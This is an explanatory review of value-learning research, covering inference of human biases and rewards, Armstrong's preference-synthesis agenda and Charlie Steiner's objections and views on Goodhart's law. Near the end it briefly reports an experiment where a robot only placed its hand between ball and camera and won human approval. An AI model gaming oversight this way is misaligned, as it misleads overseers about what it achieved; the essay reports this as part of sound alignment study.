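Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an AI could learn people's planners instead of having researchers specify them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result ruled out learning with no assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also tried two alternatives for a second assumption, either that the AI knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

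The researchers simulated people moving around randomly generated 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the chance of slipping, or discounted the future so steeply that they could choose a small reward nearby over a larger one farther away. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate the planning, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards that best explained each simulated person's behaviour.

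The score is the reward that an ideal planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. The scores given are averages over all the simulated people.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
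| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the theorem. The researchers imposed the assumption that people are close to optimal by starting from an optimal planner. Without this assumption, the method learned almost nothing useful, as the theorem would suggest, though a badly initialised network can also fail for ordinary technical reasons.

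Shah and colleagues still had reservations about learning biases, because imitating a planner with a neural network introduces errors of its own. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the network that had learned from known rewards scored about 87%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning. But this comparison favours the exact planner, which assumes that the person is optimal. Across all the simulated people, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, well below the learned ones. It still reached about 96% for two types of steep discounter without noise, so a slightly wrong assumption can do little harm. The study involved no real people, and it assumed that a person has the same biases in every task, which the researchers acknowledged is a strong assumption.

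Later work has removed much of the technical loss. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. On the 2019 grids, this method came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person, and it matched or beat the earlier method that used known rewards in every condition. In one test with simulated robot arms, the demonstrator only reached towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards, while methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

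The network needed 1,280 training tasks with known rewards to do this. In a harder version, where the demonstrations circled the wrong place, cutting the training to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each reduced the score to 2%. The rewards in simulated tasks are known because a programmer wrote them. For people, somebody has to say what they really wanted in each training example, so the labels now contain the normative assumption. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work on learning people's errors for assuming that a person's policy never changes, even though people learn.

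The harm done by a wrong model of the person depends on the kind of error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Skalse and Abate, treats it as well known that the standard models are wrong in most applications. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the theory as saying that a wrong model almost always gives a wrong reward function. The Boltzmann assumption leads to the right behaviour in the long run only if the person takes the best actions most often. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward.

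*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. If a reward function close to the true one would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, behaviour based on the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's would, given enough data. This covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal or somewhat more erratic than the observer assumed. The result doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because it concerns how well the resulting behaviour works and assumes that the person's mistakes resemble a small change in what they want. That assumption may not hold for the driver who has never heard of the back road.

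Developers of language models face the same choice when they train models on people's judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that trust raters less in any situation likely to trigger a bias, because those methods also discount raters who avoided the bias. Adjusting trust response by response avoids this problem but requires judging which responses the bias affected.

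Another approach is to intervene instead of only observing. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, while an AI sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then perceives success rates of 90% and 70%, and will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if those were the true rates. The AI can't distinguish the two users, however long it observes them. It might be able to if it knew the true rates, so this result depends on what the AI can see. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows the environment perfectly.

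Biechy and colleagues prove that an AI can detect confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures that contradict what they already believe. The AI makes one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. The same test can fail for a user who misperceives results at a fixed rate regardless of belief. It also relies on the model's normative assumption that the user wants successes. A user who kept choosing the failing option out of loyalty would look just as biased.

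## Charlie Steiner's view that values depend on the model of the person

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for giving an AI the assumptions it needs to infer what people want. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about the agenda, describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions. The goal is to produce what Armstrong calls a utility function for one person at one moment, meaning a reward function that covers every possible history of the world. He gave this approach at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other methods.

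### Armstrong's plan for building a utility function

Armstrong starts with what he calls partial preferences, which exist in a person's mental models. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. He acknowledges that treating them as preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption gets around the theorem he proved with Mindermann, which covers only behaviour.

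People have few such models in mind at any moment, so the AI also has to work out what the person would think if asked a short question. The question must be short because a long conversation can create new preferences. The AI then extends each partial preference to all possible worlds, so that a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere. It weights the results by how strongly the person holds them and adds them up. Armstrong expects this to produce compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

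Meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences) raise or lower these weights. If someone wishes he were more generous, his utility function gives his generous impulses more weight. The AI also corrects mistaken beliefs. If someone wants to date a person only because he wrongly expects it to make him happy and respected, the AI counts his desire for happiness and respect and steers him away from the relationship. The AI doesn't correct bad values, so a bigot's utility function will be bigoted.

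Armstrong cites his 2018 post on repairing other methods for the point that some models of revealed preference obscure how unrealistic their assumption of rationality is. He repairs them by saying that a choice reveals a preference only within the partial model the person was using. This is close to Filan's reading of the action set, and the AI still has the same difficult job of finding out which options the person was thinking of.

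One commenter asked how an AI could extend a preference for positive conscious experience to every possible world when nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is conscious. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences. He replied that the question was about an earlier step, in which the AI interprets a person's mental models to work out what their concepts refer to. He agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, so most of the difficulty lies in that step.

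### Steiner's objections

Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning (getting an AI to learn what people value), responded in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). He liked the plan more than most, but thought it relied too much on parts designed by hand. He compared it to image recognition, where researchers spent a long time designing features by hand before succeeding with much larger models that had almost none. He also compared value learning to building a dam, where engineers study water and concrete before they draw the blueprint.

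Steiner didn't think a larger model alone would be enough. Values appear only in descriptions of people at a certain level, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. If developers train an AI only to predict people, and give it enough computing power and data, it can predict them better by describing them at a lower level. It then doesn't need a concept of what they want. For the same reason, he thought it wouldn't work to train an AI on sensory data together with human text and then use words to pick out the concepts developers care about. Once the AI represents the world differently from people, it will also apply those concepts differently to new cases.

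This argument is about an AI with nearly unlimited resources. Steiner later wrote that treating people as goal-driven works very well for everyday purposes, though nobody with infinite computing power would do it. A more limited AI might find, as people do, that the most efficient way to predict somebody is by their beliefs and desires. Such an AI is more likely to have some concept of what people want, but that concept could still differ from theirs in unfamiliar cases.

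Philosophers say we take the intentional stance when we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Steiner wanted to give an AI an artificial version of this stance, but he stressed that it is a family of strategies for learning about people, modelling them and dealing with them. No single formula covers all of these, and economic man certainly doesn't. For example, if a friend misses a dinner, we might suppose he forgot, is angry or never wanted to come, and each explanation changes how we would interpret his other actions.

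Steiner also distrusted the agenda's use of meta-preferences. Armstrong's AI asks a person isolated questions, including some about how to combine her own preferences. Steiner thought that people often answer such questions in ways that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. He preferred an AI with an explicit model of the person, which could keep her answers consistent.

### Is this just ordinary generalisation?

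A commenter thought that Steiner was describing generalisation, the problem of getting a machine-learning system to handle cases unlike its training examples. The commenter pointed out that human brains also encode concepts differently from one another, yet a visitor to a foreign country can learn what people there value. Researchers will have to improve generalisation anyway to build a very capable AI. Such an AI could look for cases where its candidate interpretations disagree and ask people about those.

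Steiner replied that the word covers several tasks. A system that learns to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary may handle new handwriting perfectly and still fail on 33. Progress on reading new handwriting doesn't guarantee progress on converting larger numbers, because the training examples don't determine how to continue beyond them. That information has to come from the system's design or from other data. A third task is to do better than flawed examples, as when an AI watches people play a video game and learns to beat them. Steiner said this often involves a model of the people who gave the examples.

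He gave health as an example of how the level of description matters. With present technology, wanting to be healthy and wanting to keep one's organs in a particular condition may lead to the same choices. With better technology, somebody who wants to be healthy might gladly become a cyborg, while somebody who wants to preserve her organs would refuse.

The commenter's method could handle this case by having the AI ask her whether she would mind artificial lungs. It works less well if her answer depends on which arguments she heard first. Steiner expected many questions about the far future to be like this, with people giving confident but contradictory answers. He concluded that the AI should model the human and treat preferences as objects in that model, instead of trying to stay in situations where it can trust whatever people say.

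### No actual preferences to check against

In a comment on the agenda, Steiner argued that the utility function exists in the AI's model of the person, not in the person. People are clusters of atoms, and they have preferences only under a simplified description, which depends on the model used. Once designers have chosen a model of the person and a procedure for learning values, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. The AI's task is to model people as they want to be modelled.

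Armstrong answered that this was one of his reasons for talking about synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. Steiner then worried that telling people they have no actual preferences would be bad public relations. Armstrong suggested telling them that they have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties. This is a weaker claim than Steiner's, because it implies that people have preferences, though conflicting ones, before any AI examines them, whereas Steiner's wording makes even the conflicting preferences depend on how somebody describes the person.

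### Goodhart's law without a true target

In 2021, Steiner began *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts that applied this view to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its target when people optimise it. For example, scores on a 100-question test may be a good guide to how much pupils know, but if schools then teach only those 100 answers, scores will rise and education will get worse.

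Steiner objects to the usual application to AI, which supposes that people have true values V and that the AI has learned an approximation U. On that view, optimising U hard enough will probably push the world into states where U is high and V is low, so any imperfect approximation looks dangerous. Steiner argues that there is no V. To infer a person's values, an observer has to decide what to do when the person contradicts herself and how to extend her preferences to new situations, and different decisions give different values. For example, an observer can describe a reluctant heroin addict as wanting heroin or as not wanting it, and both descriptions fit the same data.

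He therefore compares models of human values with one another. In his version of the law, making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to others.

Steiner's view gives the usual verdict in easy cases. Trainers once rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they removed from a pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. Any sensible model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool. Steiner calls a preference competent if attributing it to somebody helps predict her actions across many contexts. He suggests scoring a model by its predictive usefulness in bits minus its complexity in bits. When the competent preferences overwhelmingly agree, people can see that something has gone wrong without knowing any true V.

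Here Steiner runs into the problem described in the 2018 post and gives the same example of failing to cure cancer. A good model of a person must include some human limits, but for now he relies on common sense to decide which actions count as available.

Harder cases arise when the models disagree. Suppose an AI has ten models of somebody's taste in food, and nine of them rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, while the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that averages the ratings would serve this meal instead of one that every model rates 9. Steiner wants the AI to give more weight to the pessimistic models, so that it stays in situations where reasonable models roughly agree. He argues that this caution makes sense only because none of the models is the true one, and that averaging would be correct if one were true and the AI didn't know which.

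That seems too strong, because someone who believes in true values can also distrust a rating that a model has extrapolated far beyond its data. Steiner accepted a similar point in reply to a commenter. An AI that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, and he agreed that correcting for this would keep the AI close to the training data.

Another commenter objected that Steiner had shown only that true values would be hard to find, not that they don't exist. The commenter added that assuming true values exist is the best case for an AI, so if there are none, the danger is worse or at least different. Steiner answered that he was mainly opposing the assumption that people have a utility function against which to judge the AI. The objection seems right about Steiner's argument, but it doesn't help a designer much, because nobody can check an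 AI against values they can't identify.

In *Goodhart*, the last post of the series, Steiner is more hopeful than the commenter. He thinks an AI only has to land somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that people could reasonably be said to have, rather than hit one tiny target. This is encouraging only if most of the blob is acceptable. He looks for designs that are sensitive to many kinds of human value, let people express how they want an AI to model them, avoid pushing the world into unfamiliar states and avoid obvious harm.

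By these standards, close human supervision works well as long as people understand what the AI is doing. In one experiment, people misunderstood and approved of a robot that seemed to have grasped a ball but had only put its hand between the ball and the camera. Methods that limit an AI's side effects make it cautious, but they give people only a narrow way to influence how it models them. Imitating human reasoning does better, although Steiner worries about developers pushing the imitation far beyond human ability. He doesn't offer a solution to alignment, and he leaves open how to find models of people as agents inside an AI's larger model of the world.

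In the comments there, Steiner credited Armstrong with the ideas that human preferences are under-defined and that people can just pick a way to resolve them that seems good. Both also want an AI to be careful in extreme situations, where Armstrong's agenda gives preferences less weight. Armstrong thinks the end product should be a utility function, because he expects it to stay more stable than other kinds of goal when an AI modifies itself, but Steiner doesn't aim for one. Steiner is also less interested in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in new methods that could learn the whole structure of such models.

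### Is "as they want to be modelled" circular?

An AI already needs a model of a person to find out how she wants to be modelled. Steiner admits in *Goodhart* that his standard is self-referential, but thinks this is acceptable.

This circularity isn't necessarily a problem. An AI could start with a rough model of the person, use it to infer how the person wants to be modelled, revise the model and repeat. If f(M) is the model the person wants according to model M, the AI can stop when f(M) = M. Some models fail this test. Suppose an AI assumes that a man wants whatever he chooses, but also believes him when he says that some of his habits are addictions and asks it to treat them that way. The AI's model then implies that he wants a different model, so the AI has to change it.

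The trouble is that several models can meet Steiner's standard. In one model of the reluctant addict, his considered statements are evidence of what he wants, so he doesn't want heroin and wants the AI to regard his use of it as a compulsion. In a second, he is fully rational and his statements are more behaviour, perhaps a way of getting sympathy. He wants heroin and doesn't mind if the AI thinks he does. In a third, he wants nothing, so he has no wishes about how anyone models him. The second and third are versions of the degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and the standard doesn't exclude them.

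Steiner accepts that the AI's conclusions depend on its starting assumptions. He considers some of this dependence unavoidable, because designers must at least tell the AI to learn the values of humans and not those of, for instance, evolution. The addict's case suggests that they must also tell it when to treat what people say as sincere, which is another normative assumption. They would also need to give it some idea of human limits, because an AI that began by assuming Armstrong could have cured cancer that night would have no reason to believe him when he said he couldn't.

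Steiner asks anyone with a favourite procedure for detecting values to specify how it models people, explain why that model is good and compare it with reasonable alternatives. Designers could apply the same test to his own proposal by running it from several starting models and seeing which conclusions change. They would still have to judge which starting models were reasonable.
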